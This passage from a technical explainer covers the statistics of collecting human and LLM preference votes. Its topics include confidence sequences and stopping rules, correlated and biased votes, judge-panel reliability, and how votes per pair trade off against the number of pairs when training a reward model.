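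### A rule that works for every p

A buyer who doesn't know the gap can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one after each vote, that all contain p with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee of an ordinary 95% interval applies to each number of votes separately. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains that a confidence sequence differs because "for all n" comes inside the probability statement. With δ = 0.05, all the intervals are correct in at least 95% of runs, so the buyer can look after every vote and stop for any reason.

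Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, explain how to build such a sequence by placing imaginary bets. We pick a possible value q for p and bet against it, starting with one unit of money. If the bets make enough money, q is probably wrong and we can exclude it.

One simple way to bet is to predict each vote from the earlier ones. If S of the first n votes went to the first response, predict that the next one will do so with probability s = (S + 1)/(n + 2). When it does, multiply the money by s/q. When it doesn't, multiply the money by (1 − s)/(1 − q). If p really equals q, the average multiplier is

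q × s/q + (1 − q) × (1 − s)/(1 − q) = 1

so nobody can expect to profit from betting against the true value. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of a lucky streak. If money starts at 1, never goes negative and doesn't grow on average, the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. Markov's inequality gives the same limit for a single moment, and Ville's extends it to the whole sequence. We can therefore exclude any q against which the bets have turned one unit into 1/δ.

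Multiplying all the payoffs together gives a short formula. After n votes, S of them for the first response, the interval contains every q for which

C(n, S) × q^S × (1 − q)^(n − S) > δ / (n + 1)

where C(n, S) is the number of ways to choose S votes out of n. The left side is the binomial probability of the observed count if p were q. Howard and colleagues trace the method behind this formula to a thesis that Jean Ville wrote in 1939.

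To find the preferred response, we only need to check q = 1/2. Suppose 28 of the first 37 votes on the example pair go to the first response. The left side is 124,403,620/2^37, or 0.00091. With δ = 0.05, the right side is 0.05/38, or 0.00132. The left side is smaller, so the interval excludes one half and voting can stop. One vote earlier, at 27 out of 36, the left side was 0.00137 and the right side was 0.00135, so the interval still included one half.

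The buyer can work out the stopping points before voting begins. With δ = 0.05, the first few are:

| Votes for the trailing response | Stop when the leader has |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 16 |
| 4 | 18 |
| 5 | 20 |
| 7 | 24 |
| 9 | 28 |

For the example pair, this rule stops within 28 votes half the time and within 50 votes 81% of the time. It takes about 13 votes on average when p is 0.9, and around 280 when the votes split 60 to 40.

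These numbers are far above the 5.6 votes of the lead rule with k = 3, but the lead rule always picks a response, even on an evenly split pair. The confidence sequence picks one on such a pair at most 5% of the time, however long the voting continues. Lee's fixed test for a real preference is a fairer comparison because it gives the same protection. With 42 votes, it finds a winner for the example pair 90% of the time, while the confidence sequence has found one by then only 72% of the time. With the confidence sequence, however, the buyer doesn't have to guess the gap, often finishes much earlier and can always buy more votes.

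The formula applies only to votes coded 0 and 1. If annotators can declare a tie and we code it as one half, the betting method still works with a different payoff. Each vote X multiplies the money by 1 + λ(X − q), where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the vote and small enough that the money can't go negative. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (*On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means*, 2023) allow any values between 0 and 1. In their simulations, the best betting intervals were much narrower than earlier ones. They also note that Hoeffding's and Bernstein's intervals correspond to particular ways of betting.

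### Setting a cap

On an evenly split pair, the confidence sequence usually never excludes one half, so the buyer needs a limit on the number of votes. Ren and colleagues include one in a routine for comparing two items. The buyer chooses the smallest gap that matters, Δ, and the routine stops after at most ln(2/δ)/(2Δ²) votes and returns the current majority. For Δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 185 votes.

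The routine can pick the wrong response either at a check before the cap or by majority vote at the cap. The probability of a wrong pick at the earlier checks is at most δ/2. If the gap is at least Δ, Hoeffding's bound limits the probability of a wrong majority at the cap to another δ/2, so the total error probability is at most δ. If the gap is smaller, this guarantee no longer holds, but the routine is still right at least half the time.

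Its early checks are expensive, however. Before the cap, the routine stops after n votes only if the vote share differs from one half by more than

√(ln(π²n²/(3δ)) / (2n))

This comes from a union bound over every possible stopping point, in which the nth vote's share of δ shrinks as 1/n². If votes on the example pair arrive at exactly three to one, the routine needs 109 votes to stop early, while the betting formula needs about 37. A buyer can combine Ren and colleagues' cap with the betting formula by replacing δ with δ/2 in the formula.

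If a comparison reaches its maximum number of votes without a clear winner, a team that has to ship a response can take the majority, but a team that publishes winners should record the pair as undecided.

### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

The buyer can also use a confidence sequence to tell when an estimate of p has reached the chosen half-width. *Near Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables* reports that Mnih and colleagues showed that any confidence sequence can be used to determine how many samples an estimate needs.

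For a half-width of 0.1, however, stopping early usually takes more votes than fixing the number in advance. With the betting formula and δ = 0.05, the example pair takes just over 200 votes. A fixed plan with Clopper–Pearson intervals takes 104, whatever p is. The two methods take about the same number of votes when p is 0.9, and the sequence takes fewer only for more lopsided pairs. Howard and colleagues find it surprising that their intervals can be less than twice as wide as ordinary ones, but even an interval 1.5 times as wide takes more than twice as many votes to narrow to the same width, because the number of votes needed grows with the square of that ratio.

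Mnih, Szepesvári and Audibert (2008), in *Empirical Bernstein Stopping*, try to recover some of this cost by estimating the variance as the data arrive. For votes, their bound on the error at a single check is

σ̂ × √(2 ln(3/δ)/n) + 3 ln(3/δ)/n

where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the votes so far. The first term shrinks when annotators mostly agree. The second pays for not knowing the variance in advance, and for ordinary numbers of votes it is large. After 100 votes on the example pair, the bound is typically about 0.25, compared with 0.14 for Hoeffding's. It becomes the tighter of the two only after more than 10,000 votes, or about 600 if p is 0.9.

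Mnih and colleagues expected their methods to help little when every value is 0 or 1, because no data between 0 and 1 with the same mean can have a larger variance. In simulations that estimated the mean of such data to within 10% of its value, their methods needed far fewer samples than a Hoeffding-based rule when the mean was near 0. At some intermediate means, a Hoeffding-based rule that checked less often needed fewer samples than the basic version of their method.

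That rule checked only at sample sizes that grow by a constant factor, for example after 20, 30, 45 and 68 votes. This splits δ among far fewer checks, so each interval can be narrower. Mnih and colleagues improved their own method in the same way, and found how to keep checking after every sample without losing the benefit.

A buyer of votes can plan just two checks. By the union bound, two ordinary Clopper–Pearson intervals, each with δ = 0.025, will both contain the true probability at least 95% of the time. If the first check comes after 60 votes, a split of 54 to 6 gives a half-width below 0.1, and the buyer can stop. Otherwise, the buyer continues to the second check at just over 130 votes, which is enough for any pair. This plan uses about 30 more votes than the fixed plan on close pairs and over 40 fewer on very lopsided ones.

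### The vote share after stopping early

Early stopping makes the final vote share a biased estimate of p, because voting tends to end when one response has had a run of luck. We can calculate the bias exactly for the lead rule with k = 2. It can only stop at tallies such as 2–0, 3–1 and 4–2, or the reverse. Each time the votes are level, the next two either end the contest or leave it level again, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). Adding up the vote shares at all possible finishes gives an average of

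1/2 − ((2p − 1)/2) × ln(1 − 2p(1 − p)) / (2p(1 − p))

For the example pair this is 0.81 instead of 0.75. At p = 0.6 it is 0.64.

The bias is worse for reward differences. With k = 2, 62.5% of runs on the example pair end after two unanimous votes, which makes the estimated reward difference infinite. Even the average share of 0.81 would correspond to a reward difference of about 1.47 instead of 1.10.

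When there are many similar pairs, pooling the votes removes the bias. For thousands of pairs with p = 0.75, the average of their vote shares is 0.81, but dividing all the votes for the preferred responses by all the votes collected gives 0.75. This works because a pair that stops at 2–0 contributes only two votes, while a pair with a closer split takes longer to stop and contributes more.

For a single pair, the interval from a confidence sequence is still valid when voting stops, and it is the safest result to report. If the buyer needs an unbiased estimate, a fixed number of new votes collected after the decision will provide one, as long as the estimate excludes the earlier votes.

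### Sending votes out in batches

The formulas assume that the buyer sees each vote before requesting the next. Waiting for annotators one at a time is slow, so buyers often request several votes together. Under the lead rule, if one response is ahead by j votes, the contest needs at least k − j more to end, so the buyer can request that many at once without wasting any. With k = 2, the buyer requests two votes at a time, and the example pair takes 1.6 rounds on average.

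Requesting votes in larger batches can buy more than the rule needs. With k = 3, a buyer who requests ten votes at a time pays for at least ten, although the rule needs only 5.6 on average for the example pair. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis point out that the surplus can reach the batch size minus one.

The result can also depend on how the buyer counts the surplus votes. Suppose the first three votes favour the first response and the next seven favour the second. The lead rule picks the first response if votes are counted in order of arrival, but the whole batch favours the second by seven to three. The buyer should decide before voting whether to count votes in order or only at the end of each batch, because choosing afterwards makes a chance result more likely. With a confidence sequence, the buyer can include the surplus votes, because its guarantee holds for every number of votes.

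## When votes are not independent or come from the wrong people

Every vote count so far assumes that votes are independent and come from the intended population. Real votes may be correlated, share a bias or come from the wrong people.

### What correlated votes are worth

Suppose we have m votes on one pair, each with variance p(1 − p), and any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is made up of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances of ρp(1 − p) each. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the vote share:

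p(1 − p) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m

For n independent votes the variance would be p(1 − p)/n. The two are equal when

n = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If any two votes on a comparison have correlation ρ, then n votes count as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. This effective number of votes comes from a formula in Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook on survey sampling. At ρ = 0.3, five votes count as 2.3 independent votes, and no number of votes counts as more than 1/ρ, or 3.3, because averaging can't remove the error they share.

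| Votes m | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 20 | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

The limit applies when every vote correlates with every other. Often votes correlate only within a group, such as those from one person or one team. If 20 people each vote five times on the example pair, with ρ = 0.3 between votes by the same person, each person contributes about 2.3 effective votes, for a total of about 45. A hundred people voting once each would give 100.

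For repeated votes by one person, ρ depends on how much people differ. If q is a person's chance of picking the first poem, two of their votes are both 1 with probability q². Averaged over people, the covariance of the two votes is the variance of q, so ρ is that variance divided by p(1 − p). In the three populations described earlier, ρ is 0 for the torn one, where everyone has the same q; 0.12 for the mixed one; and 1 for the split one, where nobody ever changes their vote.

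Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis warn that votes can also stop being independent if the buyer chooses the next annotator based on the tally, for example by calling in an expert when the count is close.

### Measuring the correlation

Votes from one group on one pair can't reveal the correlation, because a shared influence looks just like a different p. The buyer needs votes from several groups on the same pairs. Two votes from different groups disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two from the same group with probability 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). Dividing one by the other gives

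ρ = 1 − (disagreement within groups) / (disagreement between groups)

On the example pair, annotators from different groups disagree 37.5% of the time. If annotators from the same group disagree 30% of the time, ρ is 0.2. For a whole collection, we can calculate ρ from the average disagreement within groups and the average between groups, as long as both averages cover the same pairs. To measure the correlation between one person's votes, the buyer shows some pairs to the same people twice and treats each person as a group.

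If ρ is high, the remedy is to spread the votes over more people, teams and days.

### Biases that every vote shares

Suppose the first poem always appears on the left, and annotators slightly favour the left. If this bias adds 0.5 to the log-odds, the chance of a vote for the first poem rises from 0.75 to 0.83. Even if the votes are independent, the share for the first poem will converge on 0.83 as more votes are collected.

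This shift is the shared bias b, which is 0.08 in this example. If the vote share is within ε of the value it converges on, its distance from p is at most ε + b. More votes reduce only ε. Beyond about 21 votes, bias contributes more to the mean squared error than chance does. With 1,000 votes, a typical 95% interval runs from roughly 0.81 to 0.86, and such intervals almost never contain p.

A position bias larger than the gap between p and 0.5 also reverses the winner. If p is 0.55 but the second response always has the better position, the first response's share of the votes converges on 0.43. A majority of 269 votes would favor the preferred response 95% of the time without the bias, but with it the majority favors the wrong response 99% of the time.

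Position bias is easy to find and mostly easy to remove. If the form shows each pair in random order, the response on the left should get half of the votes across all pairs. With 1,000 independent votes, a share outside 0.47 to 0.53 suggests a bias. Collecting half of the example pair's votes in each order brings its expected share to 0.74, close to the true 0.75.

A length bias is harder to identify, because people may really prefer longer answers. Length biases the votes only if it sways the annotators more than it would sway the intended population, for example because the annotators skim and take length as a sign of quality. One check is to ask a few people to read both responses slowly and see whether the longer one still wins as often.

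A shared reading of the guidelines can bias the votes in the same direction. If the guidelines list accuracy as a criterion and a trainer explains that this means citing sources, annotators will favour responses with citations. They will also agree with each other, so the buyer can't detect the problem from agreement alone. The buyer can train two groups separately, assign annotators to them at random and compare their vote shares on the same pairs. A difference shows that the training affects the votes, but not which group's votes are closer to the population's.

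### Whose preference the votes estimate

A hundred votes by one person estimate that person's preference probability q. If the person always picks the first poem, the vote share is 1 and the interval is narrow, but the narrow interval reflects only that person's consistency. Similarly, votes from a team of specialists estimate the specialists' q, even when the buyer wants to know what ordinary users prefer.

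Suppose half of a product's users are experts, 85% of whom prefer the first response, and half are beginners, 65% of whom do. Then p is 0.75. If 80 of 100 votes come from experts, the expected vote share is 0.81. The buyer can correct this by calculating each group's share separately and averaging the two, but the result is only as precise as 58 votes from randomly chosen users, because the 20 beginners' votes get half the weight. Fifty votes from each group would be as precise as about 106 votes from randomly chosen users.

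The difference between the groups shows up in agreement rates here too. Two annotators from the same group agree 64.5% of the time on average, and two from different groups 60.5%. The buyer can't tell from these numbers whether to treat the gap as unwanted correlation or as a real difference in taste. If the groups are two labelling companies, it's probably unwanted correlation, and using more companies will help. If they are kinds of user, the buyer should decide before collecting votes what share of the population each kind makes up, and should record each voter's group.

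### Checking the annotators

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues ask how a company could tell whether annotators vote as the Bernoulli model assumes. In their model, an annotator judges a share c of pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest. The vote share then converges on cp + (1 − c)/2, so carelessness biases the estimate towards one half. With c = 0.8, the example pair's vote share converges on 0.70. If the buyer wants the reward difference, the error is larger for lopsided pairs. When p is 0.982, coin flips on 5% of votes lower the estimated difference from 4.0 to 3.1, however many votes there are.

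Liu and colleagues compare two ways of measuring c. In the first, an expert labels some of the same pairs as the annotator. They calculate how many pairs this takes from estimated preference probabilities for four datasets. On three of them, even the best possible expert check needs 100 to 500 pairs per annotator, because most of the preferences are close. The fourth needs far fewer because its preferences are clearer.

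The second method shows the annotator some pairs twice. If a careful annotator repeats their choice 95% of the time, one who flips a coin on a fifth of the pairs will repeat it 86% of the time. Agreement with an expert falls much less, from 62.5% to 60% if the careful annotator and the expert would each favour the same response with probability 0.75 on every pair. By the normal approximation, telling the two annotators apart with a 5% chance of error either way takes about 107 repeated pairs or about 4,100 expert labels.

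The method depends on careful people being consistent. If everyone's choice varies from day to day, favoring one response with probability 0.75, even a careful annotator repeats a choice only 62.5% of the time, and repeated pairs are no better than expert labels. Liu and colleagues' comparison is a calculation and doesn't establish how consistent people are, and other studies give reason to doubt that they are consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. Choices marked "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on those marked "much better". *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares each person's ratings of responses to similar prompts. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot responses, the median annotator's scores conflicted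 by 15 points or more in over half of these cases, though some conflicts may reflect real differences between the prompts.

Repeated pairs also miss people who always choose the left response, unless the second showing swaps the order.

Another check is to mix in questions with known answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that these questions should have a clear answer and look like the rest of the work. They pick the pairs on which a reward model is most certain. On most of the six datasets, the response the model scored higher matched the human label more than 90% of the time among the most certain 10% of pairs.

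They then ran an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific, a site for recruiting study participants. Some check questions were pairs chosen by this method, and others contained an explicit instruction such as "Please select the first option". For each type, the researchers compared accuracy on the remaining questions between annotators who got every check right and those who missed at least one. The gap was larger for the chosen pairs, probably because annotators could easily spot the instructions. But accuracy here means matching existing labels, so a careful person with unusual taste would also score badly.

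For the same reason, a buyer shouldn't demand a perfect score. If 95% of careful people give the expected answer to each of 20 check questions, only 36% of them will get all 20 right. A pass mark of 16 lets through 99.7% of careful annotators and 0.6% of those who flip a coin every time. It also lets through 86% of those who flip a coin on a fifth of the questions, so catching them takes about a hundred questions. Paying a bonus for passing can also lead annotators to save effort by doing just well enough to pass.

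### Many votes from one language model

A language model can vote on the same pair hundreds of times at little cost. If each call starts afresh, the votes are independent draws from that model, so the usual formulas apply to the model's probability of choosing the first response. If that probability is 0.95, a thousand calls will measure it to within about 0.014, but the result will still be about 0.20 too high as an estimate of human preference if only 75% of people prefer the first response.

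Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, to judge each of 29 pairs 50 times. On average, 13.6% of calls went against the model's own majority for that pair. Eleven calls were enough, on average, for their majority to match the 50-call majority 95% of the time. But the two models' majorities agreed on only 76% of the pairs, so a stable verdict from one model was often not the other's. On 21 of the 29 pairs, GPT-4o-mini voted mostly for the response shown first.

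The order of the responses can matter even more than this. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgements from four families of open models and found that swapping the two responses reversed 55.4% of the verdicts. Random noise alone can't explain this, because if a model picks a given response with probability q in either order, two verdicts differ with probability 2q(1 − q), which is at most one half.

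High consistency doesn't show that a judge model is accurate. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reports that, without an added bias, a judge model repeated its choice between two pieces of code 59% of the time for code generation and 50% for writing tests. Under the biases that the study tested, these rates were typically in the 80s and 70s, respectively, but the model wasn't necessarily judging the code any better. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) reports, after many thousands of repeated calls, that how much a model's verdicts vary doesn't determine how accurate their majority is, because that also depends on whether they lean towards the correct answer.

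Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, study models that train on the majority of their own answers. As with the Bluebirds images, extra votes only make a wrong majority more certain, and the researchers prove that this happens exponentially fast. In one training run on competition mathematics, the model's answers became almost unanimous while nearly all of its majority answers were wrong, and its accuracy eventually fell to zero. A reward model trained on one model's votes could amplify that model's tastes in the same way.

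### Panels of several language models

Using different models should help if they make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 items from each of three language-inference tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each item had labels from 100 people, and a model's answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority label. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.33 to 0.39, which makes the nine models worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes. On RewardBench, a set of response pairs with a known better response, they were worth 2.0. Changing the prompt or the sampling temperature made almost no difference, and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation.

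This measure somewhat overstates the dependence between the models because it correlates errors across items, and even independent voters make more errors on difficult items than on easy ones. Kohli also simulated ten human votes per item by drawing them independently from the human labels. The formula counts these as between 4.0 and 5.8 votes instead of ten. That corresponds to correlations of 0.08 to 0.16, so difficulty explains less than half of the correlation between the models on two of the tasks and about half on the third. Unanimous verdicts also show that the models share mistakes. On one task, all nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If they had made errors independently at their usual rate, about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong.

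Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, use a measure better suited to estimating p. They calculate the average squared error of the panel's vote shares against the human shares, then find how many independent human votes would give the same error. This measure counts shared bias as well as correlation, and differences in difficulty don't distort it. Their panel of 32 models, which included GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, was worth between 2.3 and 3.8 human votes on the same three inference tasks. On a separate test of whether comments were toxic, a slightly different panel was worth 1.5.

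| Panel | Task | Votes by error correlation | Equivalent human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, 9 models | language inference | 2.2 to 2.5 | not measured |
| Kohli, 9 models | response pairs | 2.0 | not measured |
| *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 set-ups | e-commerce labels | 2.6 | not measured |
| Li and colleagues, 32 models | language inference | 2.0 to 2.2 | 2.3 to 3.8 |
| Li and colleagues, 32 models | toxic comments | 1.7 | 1.5 |

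In *SynthAVE*, a study of automatic labelling for online shops, the errors of models from the same family had a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for models from different families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, and the three most correlated pairs of models in that study came from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models share more of their errors, so using better models may not make a panel more independent.

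Choosing a panel's members carefully helps more than adding new ones. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two of them with less accurate models that made different errors. This raised the panel's worth by 11% to 33%. On two of the four datasets, five models chosen this way matched the human shares better than the full set of 32 did, although the researchers chose and evaluated the panels on the same items.

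A panel cannot correct a bias that all its members share. For example, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that language models' ratings of how wordy a response was had a correlation of 0.87 with its actual length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. Adding judges or reversing the order of the responses would not remove such a difference.

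Model votes are cheap enough to be useful when a rough estimate will do. On the two-option inference task, which most resembles a preference pair, the 32 models' vote share typically missed the human share by about 0.16, making it as accurate as 3.4 human votes. Halving that error would take about 14 human votes, but Li and colleagues project that no number of similar models would achieve it. A buyer who wants models to stand in for people should therefore collect human votes on a sample of the pairs and measure how far the model and human vote shares differ.

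## Training a reward model: more pairs or more votes per pair

Estimating p accurately for every pair in a training collection would be very expensive. Suppose, for illustration, that a vote costs between $0.10 and $0.70. Hoeffding's bound requires 185 votes for a half-width of 0.1, which would cost $18.50 to $129.50 per pair. For 10,000 pairs, the total would be $185,000 to $1.3 million, compared with $1,000 to $7,000 at one vote each. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes open reward models that a team at Skywork AI trained on 26 million pairs. At the assumed prices, 185 votes on each of those pairs would cost at least $481 million.

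Training a reward model rarely requires such a precise estimate of p for each pair. The model fits all the pairs together, so it can predict p for a pair much more accurately than that pair's votes alone would allow.

### Why one vote per pair can be enough

The Bradley–Terry training loss (cross-entropy), averaged over many votes, has a slope of σ(x) − p at a reward difference of x. For a single vote y, the slope is σ(x) − y. If the model scores the two goldfish poems equally, the slope is −0.5 for a vote for the first poem and +0.5 for a vote for the second. Since 75% of votes go to the first, the average slope is −0.25, the same as with the true p.

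A single vote is therefore an unbiased label, so although it may move the model in the wrong direction, its average effect is correct. Collecting m votes on the pair leaves that average unchanged and divides the variance by m. Training also averages over thousands of pairs, and where those pairs depend on the same parameters, their errors cancel in much the same way.

Halpern and colleagues prove something similar for squared error in their work on pairwise calibration. Using the vote share of a few annotators instead of the true p adds a constant to the expected loss, equal to the average of p(1 − p) divided by the number of votes per pair. The constant is the same for every candidate model, so it doesn't change which candidate is best. Their bound on the remaining error shrinks as the number of pairs grows and doesn't depend on the number of votes per pair. But it is only an upper bound,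 so it doesn't rule out a benefit from extra votes.

The argument fails if the model memorises individual pairs. A network trained long enough to fit each vote separately will push every reward difference towards plus or minus infinity, as it would for a pair with unanimous votes.

### What another vote adds

A second vote on an old pair and a first vote on a new one cost about the same, but they can add different information. The difference is easiest to work out for a reward model that computes a weighted sum of a fixed list of features, with weights θ. Li and Xu (2026) note in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* that fitting such a model to Bradley–Terry votes is logistic regression.

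Let z be the list of differences between the two responses' features, so that the reward difference is θ·z. The second derivative of one vote's loss with respect to the weights is p(1 − p) zzᵀ, where zzᵀ is a matrix with zᵢzⱼ in row i and column j. It is the same whichever way the vote goes. Adding it up over all pairs, with m votes on each, gives the information matrix:

I = Σ m p(1 − p) zzᵀ

With enough votes, the inverse of this matrix gives the variances of the estimated weights. The variance of the predicted reward difference for a new pair is zᵀI⁻¹z.

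Suppose poems have two features, humour and rhyme, each with a weight of ln 3. In our example pair, the first poem is one point funnier and the rhymes are equally good. Each vote on this pair adds 0.1875 to the entry for humour and nothing to the entry for rhyme. After 100 votes, the standard error of the humour weight is 1/√18.75, or 0.23, but we can't estimate the rhyme weight, so we can't predict the reward difference between two poems that differ by a point in both features. If we instead use 50 of those votes on a pair that differs only in rhyme, by one point, both weights have a standard error of 0.33, and we can predict that reward difference with a standard error of 0.46.

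The matrix is the same whether the 50 humour votes come from one pair or from 50 pairs with the same feature differences. New pairs help because they usually differ in other ways too.

Once a collection has many more pairs than features, this advantage becomes small. Suppose that pairs differ at random in d independent features, each normally distributed with a variance of 1, and that most pairs are close, so that p(1 − p) is about 1/4. For N pairs with m votes each, the average squared error in the predicted reward difference for a new pair is about

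4d / (m(N − d − 1))

With 100 features and 10,000 votes in total, this gives:

| Votes per pair m | Pairs N | Typical error in reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 500 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.28 |
| 80 | 125 | 0.46 |

Going from one vote per pair to five barely matters. Each extra vote per pair hurts as much as discarding d + 1 votes, here 101 out of 10,000. The harm becomes serious only when the number of pairs approaches the number of features.

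The first row also shows how many votes pooling can save. For a close pair, a typical error of 0.20 in the reward difference gives a half-width of about 0.1 in p at 95% confidence. Reaching the same precision by voting on each pair separately would take 97 votes per pair by the normal formula, or 970,000 votes in total.

The last layer of a real reward model with eight billion parameters may have about 4,000 features, and matching the table's first row with that many would take around 400,000 pairs. Training usually adjusts the features too, but many of them may have little to do with preferences. Nobody knows the effective number of features for a given model in advance, so the table is a guide to how the trade-off works rather than a plan for collecting data.

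Li and Xu prove that the information matrix limits how accurate any method can be, even with a finite number of votes. They also address separation, a problem the matrix doesn't reveal, which occurs when some set of weights predicts every vote correctly. Doubling those weights then always lowers the loss, so no finite best fit exists. Li and Xu derive a number of votes, which depends on the pairs chosen, that makes a finite and unique best fit very likely without limiting the weights. Reaching the best possible accuracy can take more votes than that. Their theorems apply to fixed features, so at most they describe the last layer of a neural reward model.

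### When a second vote is worth buying

The calculation so far assumes that the features explain the rewards perfectly. In practice, a pair's true reward difference will deviate from any model's prediction, perhaps because one poem contains a joke that the features miss. Let τ be the standard deviation of this remainder, and let V be the noise variance of a single vote on the reward scale, which is 1/(p(1 − p)), or 5.3 for the example pair. A pair with m votes then differs from what the features predict with a variance of roughly

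τ² + V/m

More votes per pair reduce only V/m, while more pairs average out both terms. With τ = 1, collecting five votes per pair instead of one requires 63% more votes in total for the same accuracy. With τ = 0.5, it requires 18% more.

This changes if pairs themselves are expensive. Suppose that preparing a pair costs as much as a votes. We then pay a + m for each pair, and the total cost of reaching a given accuracy is lowest when

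m = √(aV) / τ

If τ is 1 and a language model writes both responses for 1% of the price of a vote, the formula gives 0.23 votes per pair, so one vote is enough. If preparing a pair costs as much as ten votes, it gives about seven. Pairs can be that expensive when clinicians have to write realistic cases for the prompts, or when each response comes from a long agent run. Long responses raise the price of each vote rather than the price of preparing the pair, because every vote requires another reading.

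Noisier votes also make it worth collecting more votes per pair. If annotators flip a coin on half of the pairs, V rises from 5.3 to about 27 for the example pair, which more than doubles m, the best number of votes per pair. But more votes don't remove the bias from coin flips, so replacing careless annotators may be better.

If the number of pairs is fixed, for example because a company has only 200 suitable prompts, collecting more votes per pair may be the only way to add data. If only the prompts are limited, though, a new pair of responses to an old prompt could add more than another vote on the old pair.

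A validation set also needs more careful labels, because it is small and a team relies on it for many decisions. The Skywork team kept its human labels for a "gold" validation set, which it used to measure each new reward model. Annotators checked this set under a strict protocol that let them use search engines and language models but required them to make the judgements themselves. Language models labelled the "silver" pairs used for training, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples.

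Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tested a related trade-off. They fine-tuned language models on yes-or-no questions with known answers, using accurate labels and cheaper ones from a small model at a tenth of the price. Their basic method did best with only cheap labels when the budget could buy 65 accurate labels, with a mix of 90% cheap labels when it could buy 257, and with only accurate labels when it could buy 4,097.

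A nine-vote majority on the example pair also costs nine times as much as a single vote and is more accurate, picking the preferred response 95% of the time instead of 75%. But Mallen and Belrose's cheap labels repeated the small model's mistakes, which don't average out the way independent voters' errors do. Single votes should therefore remain the better choice up to larger budgets than in their experiment.

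### Training on the majority label

A team with several votes per pair can train on all of them or reduce them to one majority label. Training on all the votes is the same as using the vote share as the label. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) compares the two methods for logistic regression. If the model is correct and the features are normally distributed, the variance of the estimated weight direction falls as 1/m when training uses all m votes per pair, but only as 1/√m when it uses the majority label.

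This is because a majority label is uncertain only if p is within about 1/√m of one half. For other pairs, the label is nearly always the same, so it gives little information about how strong the preference is. We can calculate the loss for a single pair by treating the majority as one vote with its own probability of being 1. The table gives the number of ordinary votes that carry as much information about p as one majority label, assuming the trainer knows m and allows for it.

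| Votes behind the label | p = 0.5 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 2.4 | 0.2 |

At p = 0.9, the majority label from nine votes gives less information about p than a single vote. On close pairs, the majority label keeps most of the information in the votes. Cheng and colleagues likewise find that majority labels lose least when most examples are close to an even split. When most examples have a clear preference, majority labels can make the data separable, which makes the fit unstable.

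Majority labels also exaggerate rewards. For the example pair, the log-odds of a single vote are 1.10, but a model trained on majority labels would learn the log-odds of the majority, which are 1.69 with three votes, 2.16 with five and 2.97 with nine. Cheng and colleagues show that the weights as a whole grow roughly as √m. They also prove that nobody can recover the true scale from majority labels without knowing how many votes each label stands for and how votes depend on rewards. Anyone publishing majority labels should at least report the number of votes behind them.

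The exaggeration matters in reinforcement learning, which usually balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the original model. The ideal final model multiplies the original odds between two responses by e^(x/β), where x is their reward difference and β is the strength of the penalty. This is a standard formula, restated in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026). If β is 1 and the original model produces the two poems equally often, the final model produces the first poem three times as often as the second with the correct reward difference, but 8.7 times as often with five-vote majority labels. A stronger penalty can correct the average exaggeration, but not the differences in exaggeration between pairs.

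#### When all the votes point to the wrong winner

There is a serious argument for majority labels when the reward model can't represent people's preferences. Suppose a collection contains many poems in three styles, and the model can only give each style one reward. People vote as follows:

| Comparison | Share preferring the first style |
|---|---|
| Funny or sad | 55% |
| Funny or cryptic | 55% |
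| Sad or cryptic | 95% |

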